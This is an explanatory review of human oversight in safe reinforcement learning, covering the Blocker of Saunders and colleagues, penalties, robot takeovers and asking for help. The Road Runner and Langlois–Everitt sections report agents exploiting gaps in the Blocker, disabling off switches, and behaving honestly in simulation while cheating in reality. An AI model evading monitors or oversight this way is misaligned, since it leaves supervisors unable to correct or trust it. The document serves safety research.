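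The Blocker gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the situation resembles those in which the supervisor intervened. It blocks the action if the score is above a chosen threshold. Suppose an unsafe action scores 0.2 and a harmless one scores 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 allows both, 0.15 blocks only the unsafe one, and 0.05 blocks both. Because allowing an unsafe action is a catastrophe here, Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a very low threshold and raising it only until the agent can learn the game.

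Testing a threshold on the recorded examples shows only whether it catches the dangers the supervisor saw. The agent meets new situations as it improves, and the test doesn't show how the Blocker will rate a danger that looks different from all the recorded ones.

### What the Blocker prevented

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, they caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders*, under either the human supervisor or the Blocker, and still learned to play well. In *Road Runner*, deaths fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000, but the agent still died every few minutes of play.

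The researchers found no sign that blocking made the games harder to learn, even though it meant that the same button no longer always had the same effect. The scores of the blocked agents rose faster than those of agents that only received penalties.

In *Pong*, the same Blocker also worked for agents it had not been trained on. The researchers tested it on several versions of the original agent, one agent that used a different learning algorithm, and one that they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped every attempt to enter the zone, and all the agents mastered the game. So 4.5 hours of human supervision can protect many agents, at least when the danger is as easy to recognise as a paddle near the bottom of the screen.

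### Why penalties alone did not stop the agent

HIRL both blocks and penalises unsafe actions, so Saunders and colleagues also trained agents with penalties but no blocking after an initial phase. During that phase, a supervisor blocked every catastrophe, as in HIRL. Afterwards, unsafe actions reached the game and the agent lost points for them.

The penalised agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to be converging to zero in any game.

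One possible reason was that the *Pong* agent chose its actions partly at random, so even a very unlikely action would occasionally come up. Another was that the agent forgot what it had learned. To test these explanations, the researchers counted how often a trained HIRL agent still proposed unsafe actions with the Blocker on, so that these attempts did not cause catastrophes. They varied whether the agent chose at random according to its learned probabilities or always took the most probable action, and whether it kept learning.

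| How the agent chose | Still learning? | Attempts per episode (standard error) | About one attempt in |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, by learned probabilities | Yes | 0.012 (0.004) | 83 episodes |
| Always the most probable action | Yes | 0.079 (0.017) | 13 episodes |
| At random, by learned probabilities | No | 0.003 (0.001) | 333 episodes |
| Always the most probable action | No | 0 (0) | no attempts |

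Stopping the learning helped, but removing the randomness while the agent was still learning did not. The probability that the trained agent gave to an unsafe action kept moving between one in a billion and 30%. This may explain why the agent without randomness did worst, since it chose an unsafe action whenever that action became the most probable one.

Saunders and colleagues explain the forgetting in a shorter 2018 version of the paper. Once an agent has learned to avoid an action, its new experience no longer includes that action. As the network adjusts to this experience, it gradually loses what it learned from the penalties. Eventually the agent tries the action again and is penalised again, which restarts the cycle.

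*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) described this cycle a year before HIRL. It introduced a very simple game in which a player on a hill earns more the further right they stand, but falls off if they go too far. A standard agent quickly learned the solution, which is to turn back near the edge, but with more training it switched to always moving right and fell.

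Many agents learn from a stored collection of recent experiences. When old accidents drop out, nothing in the data discourages the agent from repeating them. Keeping every experience only postpones the problem, because accidents become a shrinking share of the total.

To fix this, Lipton and colleagues added a second network that predicts whether an accident will follow within a few steps. Half of its training examples always come from the moments before past accidents, so the network does not forget them. The agent loses reward in proportion to the predicted danger. In the hill game, agents with the second network stopped falling within 14 attempts. In *Seaquest*, the agent with the second network earned more points than the standard one but lost lives about as often.

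The Blocker also stores knowledge of danger outside the agent, but it prevents accidents instead of making them less attractive to the agent. The Blocker does not change during the agent's later training, so nothing the agent experiences can erase that knowledge.

The last row of the *Pong* table suggests that an agent that has stopped learning might be safe without a Blocker. But the engineers would have to freeze it at a good moment, because an agent frozen when its probability of an unsafe action was 30% would keep that probability.

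### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty may also fail because it is too small. Suppose the agent receives the penalty *P* as soon as it takes an unsafe action. Let *G*max be the most it could earn afterwards and *G*min the least it can be sure of earning if it acts safely. The unsafe action is never worthwhile if

*G*max − *P* < *G*min, or *P* > *G*max − *G*min.

Saunders and colleagues chose penalties larger than the highest return their agents achieved, by 46 points in *Pong* and 15,000 in *Road Runner*, so no later success could make up for a penalty.

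The calculation changes if the harm comes later. A car may be going too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian, although it has not hit anyone yet. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, work out the penalty for this case. They assume that harm follows an unsafe action within at most *H* steps, and that the agent then loses *C* at every step for ever. If rewards lie between *r*min and *r*max, the argument runs as follows:

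1. After an unsafe action, the agent can earn at most *r*max for *H* steps before the losses begin. Its return is at most [*r*max(1 − *γ^H*) − *Cγ^H*] / (1 − *γ*).
2. After a safe action, the agent can stay safe for ever and earn at least *r*min at each step. Its return is at least *r*min / (1 − *γ*).
3. The safe action is therefore always better if *C* > (*r*max − *r*min) / *γ^H* − *r*max.

Losing *C* at every step is worth the same as a single loss of *C* / (1 − *γ*) at the moment of harm. With rewards between 0 and 1 and *γ* = 0.99, the minimum sizes are:

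| Steps before the harm, *H* | Minimum loss per step, *C* | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,100 |

The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay because the discount factor reduces the weight of distant losses.

The proof assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. In an uncertain environment, an agent that maximises its average return will still take a small risk for a large enough gain, as the can collector does when its battery is low. Thomas and colleagues outlined an extension to uncertain environments but did not test it.

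Their result also describes the best possible policy, which an agent does not yet have while it is learning. In simulated walking tasks, their agent used a learned world model to anticipate falls and fell far less often than agents without a model, but it still fell while learning. Raising the penalty reduced falls but also slowed learning.

Some learning algorithms don't allow large penalties. The *Space Invaders* agent used Double DQN, a variant of Q-learning, with "clipped" rewards, meaning that the software turned every gain into +1 and every loss into −1. Clipping keeps large numbers from disrupting the network's training, but it also meant that the agent lost no more by shooting its own barrier than it gained by hitting one alien. Judging by the scales of the published graphs, the agent that only received penalties caused fewer than 100 catastrophes in 16 million frames of *Pong* but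 more than 100,000 in 7 million frames of *Space Invaders*, which suggests that clipping made a large difference.

Designers do not always know the range of rewards in advance. In *ROSARL* (2023), the agent estimates the necessary penalty from the rewards it has received so far and updates the estimate as it learns. A better estimate makes the unsafe action a bad choice in theory, but a network can still forget the penalty.

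### How the agent got past the Blocker

*Road Runner* has a well-known flaw that rewards dying. An agent that dies at the right moment gets to repeat part of the first level, where it earns more points than it would on the harder second level. A person would soon move on, but a reinforcement learner can settle on dying as its regular strategy.

The first Blocker prevented the usual version of this trick, and deaths stayed rare for most of the training run. After about 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. Videos showed the agent going to a part of the screen that looked quite different from the rest and waiting there for the coyote. The Blocker had apparently not learned to recognise the danger there.

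The agent was exploring at random, without a plan to defeat the Blocker, when it came across a death that the Blocker failed to prevent. It earned points for that death, so it repeated it. A test on recorded examples can't predict this kind of failure. A Blocker might miss only one dangerous situation in 1,000 on such a test, but if that situation earns points, the agent will learn to keep returning to it. The forbidden zone in *Pong* offers no extra points, so an ordinary *Pong* agent isn't rewarded in this way for finding situations the Blocker misses.

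Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 frames the Blocker had learned from. Retraining on the corrected labels reduced the average death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Most of the failures therefore came from errors in the supervisor's data, and more hours of supervision would not necessarily have removed them.

Robotics researchers have since had the same problem with classifiers that detect whether a robot has completed its task. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) notes that a classifier with up to 95% precision on recorded data can still make many mistakes once the robot is learning. Its method has people correct the labels during training and retrains the classifier each time.

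In *Road Runner*, the researchers found the gap because deaths are easy to count. Nobody could have found it by reading the Blocker's weights, which is a reason to prefer readable safety rules where they can be written.

### How learning algorithms respond when someone overrides them

An agent may learn to avoid the supervisor instead of the danger. Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that whether this happens depends partly on which of several common learning algorithms the agent uses.

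In the main test, the agent chooses between doing a task in reality and doing it in a simulation. Either way, it can complete the task as intended or gain one extra point by exploiting a flaw in the reward. The real task is worth two points more than the simulated one. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor stops the run and the agent loses three points.

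They also tested the algorithms in a small grid world where a supervisor can interrupt the agent unless it first disables its off switch.

| Algorithm | Task chosen | Cheats in simulation? | Cheats in reality? | Disables the off switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Virtual" Sarsa | Real | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Empirical" Sarsa | Simulated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Real | No | Yes | Yes |

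The Q-learning agent cheated without trying to evade the supervisor, who caught it every time. Q-learning's update rule adds the value of the best action in the next state, whether or not the supervisor would allow that action. The agent learns as if nobody would ever intervene, so it has no reason to disable the switch.

Sarsa adds the value of the next action instead of the best one, and "next action" can mean two things when a supervisor is present. The "virtual" version uses the action that the agent's own policy would have chosen, so it ignores the supervisor, like Q-learning. The "empirical" version uses the action actually carried out, so it accounts for future interventions. The agent using this version chose the simulated task, where nobody would stop it.

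Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most reward. They found the policy with the highest reward, which was to behave honestly in the simulation and cheat in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning may be preferable here, even though it earned less reward, because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

Ignoring interference can also be a disadvantage. In another test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. The agent trained with Q-learning drank it because it ignored the loss of control over its later actions. Agents trained with empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided it.

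These results depend on what the agent records. Langlois and Everitt's agents learned from the action that was carried out, whereas a HIRL agent learns from the action it proposed, together with the penalty. The HIRL agent treats being blocked as a consequence of the proposed action, so it can learn to stop proposing that action, but it can also learn which unsafe actions the Blocker fails to block. An agent that recorded only the replacement action would not learn to avoid the Blocker, but it also would not learn that its own choice was unsafe, so it would always need the Blocker.

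Langlois and Everitt's proof for Q-learning also requires the agent to carry out every action in every state repeatedly, which a reliable supervisor prevents. The proof covers agents that store their values in a table and may not hold for those that use neural networks.

An agent can learn to avoid interventions without learning the task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) give an example in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, where a supervisor stops a simulated spacecraft when it descends too fast near the ground. One agent, trained only to avoid being stopped, learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. This problem becomes smaller as the interventions indicate the right behaviour more exactly. HIRL largely avoids it because the agent still receives the game's ordinary rewards.

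### How many hours the supervisor needs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the supervisor's time, *C*, with a simple formula:

*C = t × ρ × N*.

Here *t* is the time the person needs for each observation, *ρ* is the number of observations for every attempted catastrophe, and *N* is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In *Pong*, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120:

*0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds*, or about 4.4 hours.

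The number is low because a new agent attempts catastrophes often. After about 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid them and tried one only about once in 100,000 observations. If the supervisor had started with an agent like that, the time would have been

*0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 seconds*, or about 111 days without a break.

At eight hours a day, that is 333 days of work to teach a network to recognise a paddle at the bottom of the screen. Examples of danger take longer to collect when the agent starts out safer, so starting with an imitator reduces accidents but can greatly increase the human time needed to train a Blocker.

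The supervisor's decisions can also make examples of unsafe actions rarer. In *Space Invaders*, the agent starts on the left. After the supervisor blocked it from shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and rarely went near the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that labelling enough shots at all three would take 70 hours. They solved this by starting some episodes in the middle or on the right, which is not possible in many real tasks.

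With this change, the supervisor labelled about 40,000 frames in four hours. The 2018 version of the paper gives 125 hours as the time needed to supervise the whole training run of 5 million frames. At 10,000 frames an hour, it would take 500 hours, so the 125-hour figure is right only if each labelled frame stands for four frames of play. That is plausible because the agent chose an action on every fourth frame. Either way, the Blocker saved at least 120 hours of supervision.

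The formula counts only the time spent watching, not the time spent correcting labels, choosing the threshold and checking whether the Blocker still works. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) argues more generally that people may intervene less often while the total work of oversight grows, because labelling, audits and maintenance take up more time.

### What faster learners change

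These estimates date from 2017, when an agent typically needed millions of frames to learn a game. Researchers now often test agents on the Atari 100k benchmark, which *Optimistic World Models* (2026) describes as 26 games with 400,000 frames each, or roughly two hours of play per game. The agent makes about 100,000 decisions in each game. At 0.8 seconds per decision, a person could supervise the entire run in 22 hours and would not need a Blocker until the agent started learning again.

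Harder tasks still take much longer. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025) reports the first agent to outperform human experts in the survival game *Crafter* within 10 million steps. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) trains agents on ten difficult Atari games for 200 million frames each. The table uses the old figure of 0.8 seconds per decision for all three and assumes that the agents in the last row act on every fourth frame.

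| Training run | Decisions | Time to supervise all of them |
|---|---|---|
| One game of Atari 100k | 100,000 | 22 hours |
| *Crafter* | 10 million | 2,222 hours |
| One difficult Atari game | 50 million | 11,111 hours |

At 2,000 working hours a year, supervising the *Crafter* run would take one person over a year, and the difficult Atari game more than five. The original conclusion that constant supervision takes too much human time therefore still holds for long training runs, but no longer for short ones.

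Faster learning does not necessarily reduce the human time needed to train a Blocker, because an agent that learns from fewer mistakes also gives the Blocker fewer examples. Saunders and colleagues suggested using an agent that looks for catastrophes early on, while the supervisor is there to block them, or calling the supervisor only when the agent comes near a dangerous or unfamiliar region. Later methods hand part of the decision to a trained model, as *UniIntervene* (2026) does for robots.

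### Dangers that come too early, too fast or too late

Saunders and colleagues tested only catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment. The supervisor had to recognise that one was about to happen and know a move that prevented it, which takes no skill at the game. Losing a point in *Pong* is different, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. A supervisor would have to recognise that mistake when it happens, and a Blocker would have to learn to do the same from the screen. The exact Atari shields had the same difficulty with *Bowling*, but they could look further ahead with more computation.

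The task must also leave the person enough time to intervene. *AtariBench* (2026) gives an example from *Assault*, where an enemy shot reaches the player about 0.2 seconds after it appears. The *Pong* supervisor averaged about 0.8 seconds per observation, four times as long. Researchers can slow down a game but not real traffic. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders notes that even safety drivers in self-driving cars can struggle to notice a problem and react in time. He considers a chatbot a more suitable case, because a person can read each reply before the user sees it.

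In all three experiments, catastrophes were possible from the start of the game. To see the dangers of *Road Runner*'s second level, the supervisor would have had to watch until the agent got there, which would have increased the work by orders of magnitude. Saunders says that when new dangers can appear late in training, either a person has to watch the whole time or the system has to detect new situations and bring the person back. The detector then has to be as reliable as the Blocker, since nobody would be watching to stop the agent if it missed a new danger.

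## Robots taught by human takeovers

The person who supervised the Atari agents blocked one action at a time. A robot's supervisor usually takes the controls for a few seconds, steers the robot out of trouble and lets go. The takeover shows that the robot was doing badly, and it may also show what the robot should have done instead. Learning methods differ in which of these two pieces of information they use.

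They also need very different amounts of human time. Training the *Pong* Blocker took 4.5 hours of supervision, whereas some of the robots below learned a whole task in under half an hour. But many researchers count only the time a person spends correcting the robot, not the time spent watching it.

### Two early methods

Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016), in *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*, trained an agent to steer a car in the racing game *Assetto Corsa*. They could not speed up the game or read its internal state, so the agent had to practise in real time, as it would on a road. A person drove for about two hours, and a network learned to copy the driving. They trained a second network to supply the reward, using another hour of driving in which each image was labelled by whether the car was in the correct lane.

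A third network learned to recognise danger from examples in which the instructor deliberately drove on and beyond the edge of the road, which is harmless in a game. During reinforcement learning, this network switched control to the imitation policy whenever the car seemed in danger. The takeovers were automatic, but they relied on what a person had taught the networks.

In the first three training periods, of about 25 minutes each, an agent that started from the imitation policy had 67 accidents per period without automatic takeovers and 47 with them. Over the 120 periods that Hilleli and El-Yaniv tabulate, the totals were about 6,200 accidents without takeovers and 3,400 with them. Takeovers became rarer as the agent improved, and it eventually completed tracks without an accident. But 3,400 accidents would be far too many for a real car, and the test was easy, with the car driving at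 a steady 50 km/h and no other vehicles on the road.

In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) put a live person in charge of the takeovers. Four participants taught a simulated drone to land on a small platform. Each first demonstrated the landing, then watched the drone try and held down a joystick trigger to take over when it went wrong. The policy learned to copy everything the person did, including the corrections.

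After ten demonstrations and ten supervised attempts, the drone landed successfully 90% of the time, compared with 76% after 20 demonstrations alone. The combination also needed 38% less human data, because a correction covers only part of a flight. The human input came to about 1,575 actions, or two and a half minutes at the controls. Takeovers without any demonstrations worked worst, since a drone that starts by acting randomly needs almost constant correction before it learns anything stable.

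The exact percentages are uncertain because the study had only four participants. But the advantage of corrections is plausible because they show the learner how to recover from its own mistakes, which is also why DAgger works. Goecks and colleagues acknowledge that a person still has to supervise the drone at all times.

### RLIF: the takeover as a penalty

A robot that learns by copying human corrections is only as good as those corrections. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, a car that imitates the driver learns to brake at the last moment, when slowing down earlier would have been better.

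*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), short for "reinforcement learning from intervention feedback", uses the timing of the takeover instead. The robot gets a reward of −1 for the action just before a takeover and 0 for every other action. It learns to act so that nobody needs to take over, and the person's own actions are only additional experience to learn from.

Reinforcement learning passes the penalty back to earlier actions. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action that leads to a takeover 50 steps later loses about 0.6 in value. The robot can therefore learn to avoid the situation that made the emergency braking necessary. In theory, the size of RLIF's penalty doesn't matter because there is no other reward to outweigh, whereas HIRL's penalty had to outweigh anything the agent could gain from the game.

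To test how much the supervisor's skill matters, Luo and colleagues used simulated supervisors. Each had one policy for acting and a separate value function for judging the robot. The supervisor usually took over with 95% probability if the value function rated the supervisor's action better than the robot's by more than a margin *δ*, and with 5% probability otherwise. The table shows the results with the least skilled supervisors, on a scale where a good reference policy scores 100:

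| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF, takeovers based on judgement | RLIF, random takeovers | Copying the corrections (HG-DAgger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robotic hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping on one leg | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

HG-DAgger is a version of DAgger in which the person decides when to take over. It did roughly as well as the supervisors or somewhat better, while RLIF did much better than they did. Random takeovers worked much worse, so most of RLIF's advantage came from the supervisor's choice of when to take over.

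This set-up favours RLIF because the simulated supervisors could judge much better than they could act. The same is often true of people; a passenger, for example, may notice bad driving without being a good driver. When the researchers made the value function less accurate, the robot's performance fell.

The theory also separates judging from acting. Let *V\** be the expected return of the best possible policy, *V*exp that of the supervisor's own policy, and *V*ref that of the policy the supervisor judges by. The return of a policy learned with RLIF then falls short of *V\** by at most

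*min(V\* − V*ref*, V\* − V*exp*) + δε / (1 − γ)*.

Here *ε* measures how often the learned policy disagrees with the supervisor's policies. The corresponding bound for DAgger uses only *V\* − V*exp. Suppose the best policy earns 100, the supervisor earns 40, and the policy behind the supervisor's judgement would earn 90. With *δ* = 1, *ε* = 0.05 and *γ* = 0.99, the last term is 5. The shortfall is then at most 15 for RLIF and 65 for DAgger.

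The result assumes that the supervisor follows the rule above, taking over with a probability of more than half when the robot does badly. It also assumes that neither of the supervisor's two policies would itself provoke more takeovers than necessary. The result limits how poor the final policy can be, but not how much harm the robot does during training.

A person also supervised a real robot arm as it learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. After 20 minutes of training, including pauses and resets, the arm succeeded in every trial. In a second task, unfolding a cloth, it succeeded in 95% of trials.

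The robot's only goal is to avoid takeovers, so the supervisor has to step in when the robot does nothing useful as well as when it is in danger. Otherwise the robot could learn to stand still, much as the spacecraft trained by Pronovost and colleagues learned never to land.

### HIL-SERL: corrections stored with demonstrations

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, added a reward for completing the task. Their system, HIL-SERL, trains a robot arm as follows:

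1. A person operates the robot by remote control to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. This takes around five minutes. A classifier learns from these images to recognise when the task is complete.
2. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration store.
3. The robot practises and receives a reward only when the classifier recognises success. The person watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or heads for trouble.
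4. The software saves the robot's own experience in a second store. It saves the person's corrections in both.
5. Each training batch takes half its examples from either store, so the policy sees corrections far more often than it would in a single pool.

For example, if the demonstration store holds 2,000 steps and the other holds 40,000, each step in the first comes up 20 times as often as a step that is only in the second. The policy uses these steps to estimate which actions lead to success and doesn't have to copy them, so it can drop a clumsy correction once it finds something better.

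The researchers trained 12 policies, most of them for assembly work. The table shows a selection. Apart from the last two tasks, the imitator was trained with HG-DAgger on as many attempts as HIL-SERL and a comparable number of corrections:

| Task | Hours of training | Imitator's success | HIL-SERL's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 | 26% | 100% |
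| Clipping a cable in place | 1.25 | 95% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard with two arms | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 100% |

Each policy had 100 test trials, so a perfect score is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The robots also finished faster than the imitators, averaging 5.4 seconds instead of 9.6, because discounting favours early rewards.

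To see how much the corrections contributed, the researchers trained robots on 200 demonstrations with no takeovers. These robots inserted the memory card in 48% of trials and never fitted the dashboard, but they flipped the object in every trial. The Jenga robot was also trained without live corrections, because a person cannot usefully correct a whip while it is swinging.

In the tasks for which Luo and colleagues plot takeovers, the share of steps the person controlled gradually fell to zero. Early takeovers were long, and later ones only corrected small errors. With HG-DAgger, the share did not fall consistently.

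The researchers warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task for the robot. The software then learns to expect success from the situation before the takeover, although the robot could not have succeeded from there alone. This overestimate can make training unstable. It may also make a dangerous situation look promising if the person always rescues the robot from it, because HIL-SERL does not penalize needing a rescue.

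The robot's low-level controller provided some of the safety during training by limiting how hard the robot could push against objects. The assembled computer started up afterwards, so at least those parts still worked. But the main measures were success, speed and takeovers, which do not count any harmful actions the robot took before the person could react.

### PVP4Real: mobile robots near people

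Unlike a robot arm, which can learn behind a barrier, a delivery robot has to move among people. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a wheeled delivery robot to drive along a corridor with obstacles and people. They also trained this robot and a four-legged one to follow a person. During training, people sometimes walked straight into the delivery robot's path, so the supervisor had to be ready to stop it.

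Their method, PVP4Real, teaches the robot to copy the person's action during a takeover. It also sets a target value of +1 for that action and −1 for the robot's action that the person interrupted. Reinforcement learning then spreads these values to earlier steps. Like RLIF, the method uses no separate reward, but it assumes that the person's actions are optimal.

Training took 2,000 steps at five steps per second, or about seven minutes of supervision. With computing delays, each session lasted up to 15 minutes. Peng and colleagues compared the result with behavioural cloning on about 2,000 steps of human driving, using 20 trials per test:

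| Test in the corridor | Behavioural cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | 25% | 100% |
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoiding a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Stopping for someone who appears suddenly | 60% | 100% |

The four-legged robot successfully followed a person in every trial, including through sharp turns that never occurred in training. The cloned policy lost the person on every sharp turn. The recordings it learned from probably never showed the person leaving the camera's view, whereas the supervised robot had lost sight of someone in training and a human had corrected it.

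Seven minutes is very little human time, but the delivery robot still failed in two of the 20 trials with a walking person, by colliding or getting stuck. That is too often for a robot without a supervisor, and 20 trials are too few to measure the rate of rare accidents.

### UniIntervene++: automatic help with a human backstop

Even when a robot learns quickly, somebody has to decide again and again whether to take over. *UniIntervene++* (October 2026), which builds on HIL-SERL, gives most of this work to a second learning agent. At intervals, this agent chooses who controls the robot next:

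- the robot's own policy, which is still learning;
- a controller that steers the robot back towards a successful demonstration;
- a program called CodePolicy, which moves the gripper through the task step by step, using the estimated positions of the objects.

The second agent earns the task's reward minus a small penalty for using help, so it learns to stop using help once the robot can manage without it. Early on, it might rely on the helpers so much that the policy never practises. To prevent this, the system regularly runs the policy without help for a while and lengthens these periods as the policy improves.

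The researchers compared four methods on five tasks with a real robot arm, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. Each method had 60 test trials per task:

| Method | Average success | Share of training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL, which recovers by following one demonstration | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene, which learns when and how to help beforehand | 83.7% | 18.8% |
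| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

HIL-SERL did worse here than in its original experiments, perhaps partly because it had less time to train. The USB task, for example, took 29 minutes of training in this comparison, but the similar task in the original study took two and a half hours. The reduction in human control is probably too large for shorter training to explain fully.

The robot still needed a lot of help, most of it automatic. On average, an automated helper or a person controlled 56% of the training steps. In a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

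The researchers tested the robot without CodePolicy and without human corrections on two tasks, and it never succeeded at either. Much of the human effort had therefore moved from the joystick to setting up the helpers, and the 0.8% does not include that work.

The automatic helpers handled missed grasps and poor alignment, but a person still had to prevent harm. According to *UniIntervene++*, the remaining human takeovers occurred mainly early in training, when the inexperienced policy could enter unsafe states.

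### Hours of correcting and hours of watching

In the ring task, UniIntervene++ trained for 131 minutes, and a person controlled 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds of correction. If the person has to be ready to prevent an accident throughout, training takes 131 minutes of human time, more than 300 times as much.

The same distinction applies to the other methods. In HIL-SERL, the share of human control fell to zero, but an operator supervised the robot throughout training, so most of the one to six hours per task count as human time. Goecks and colleagues' participants spent two and a half minutes correcting and demonstrating, but their 20 attempts could have taken up to 16 minutes. Peng and colleagues' figure of seven minutes includes time spent watching. The more recent *ReF-HIL* (2026) evaluates autonomous success, human intervention and speed, so readers again have to work out the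 watching time from the length of training.

Saunders and colleagues' labour formula for Atari counted every observation the supervisor had to look at. Even by this stricter standard, the labour required has fallen a great deal. For many tasks, a person can now watch a robot's entire training in an hour or two, so a Blocker is often unnecessary. The reduction disappears if someone also has to watch the robot after training.

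Rare takeovers also make it harder for the supervisor to stay attentive. Someone who intervenes for only 24 seconds in two hours can easily be looking away when the robot needs correcting, which is less likely for someone who corrects it every few seconds.

A late takeover can fail to prevent the harm, and it also affects learning. Suppose a supervisor needs 0.8 seconds to react, about as long as the *Pong* supervisor spent on each observation. At five actions per second, the robot takes four more actions after its mistake, and the penalty falls on the last of them. Reinforcement learning can eventually trace the penalty back to the mistake. If a takeover follows whatever the robot does after the mistake, it learns that the later actions are all equally bad and that only avoiding the mistake helps. A policy that only copies the correction cannot trace the problem back this way.

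If the supervisor misses a danger, RLIF records a reward of 0, the same as for a good action. PVP4Real also treats any uninterrupted action as acceptable. A supervisor who always misses the same kind of danger therefore teaches the robot to treat that danger as safe. Occasional misses do less damage, because other takeovers in similar situations still supply the penalty. RLIF's simulated supervisors missed 5% of the times they should have stepped in, and the robots learned well.

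Inconsistent supervisors cause a related problem. If one person takes over when a robot comes within a metre of someone and another waits until it is within 30 centimetres, the same action may be penalized under one supervisor but not the other. The robot then learns a compromise between the two standards. HIL-SERL is less sensitive to such differences because its measure of success does not depend on when people take over, but for the same reason it does not learn from takeovers which actions are dangerous.

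### Feedback after the fact

People can judge recordings later instead of watching in real time. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, propose a method called Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). After each round of practice, the software cuts some of the agent's runs into segments, and a person marks a segment as unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it.

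The software then has to work out which moments were to blame. It gives every state in a segment the segment's label and trains a classifier on the result. With enough data, the classifier estimates the probability that a state is safe as

*p*safe = *d*good / (*d*good + *d*bad),

where *d*good and *d*bad measure how often the state appears in safe and unsafe segments. A truly unsafe state appears only in unsafe segments, so its probability is 0. A harmless state can appear in both. If a stretch of road appears 40 times in safe segments and 60 times in segments that end in a crash, its probability is 40%, and the classifier wrongly treats it as unsafe.

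In theory, the estimates can therefore err only by overstating harm, so a policy that keeps estimated harm within the limit also keeps actual harm within it. This holds only if the person never mislabels a segment, the feedback covers every state, and the classifier is ideal. A neural network only approximates an ideal classifier.

Longer segments need fewer labels but make it harder to tell which steps were at fault. For 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps each, judging every step would take a million labels. Segments of 50 steps would take 20,000, and one label per run would take 1,000. RLSF reduces the number further by showing the person only runs that contain enough states unlike those already judged. The number of questions therefore depends on how varied the agent's behaviour is, not on a fixed schedule, and falls as that behaviour becomes familiar.

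*TraCeS* (2025) uses a single label for each run, a person's decision to accept or reject it. It estimates how much each step contributed to a rejection, assuming that a run cannot become acceptable again once it has broken a rule. Unlike RLSF, it doesn't require knowing the number of safety rules or how much violation is allowed.

Judging recordings saves time because the person can do it whenever it suits them and can skip most of the recordings. But as with penalties alone, nothing blocks an unsafe action, and the agent may repeat it many times before the next round of feedback. The method is therefore reasonable only in a simulator or where mistakes do little harm.

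### When an agent asks for help

Watching takes so much time because the person has to notice the danger. If the agent could detect when it was uncertain and ask for help, the person could do other work between questions.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study when this can be safe. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of avoiding it throughout is the product of the probabilities for the actions it takes. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step therefore has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The agent can ask a mentor what to do, but the aim is to ask rarely.

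Their first result is that, in general, an agent must either keep asking the mentor for help at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The second is that if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn, the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks towards zero, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

This guarantee also requires that what the mentor would do in one situation be almost as safe in another that closely resembles it. The agent can then reuse the mentor's answers in similar situations and ask again when a situation is too different from any it has asked about. The mentor doesn't need to be perfect, but the mentor's risk carries over to the agent. A mentor who is 99.99% safe at each step has about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within 1,000 steps.

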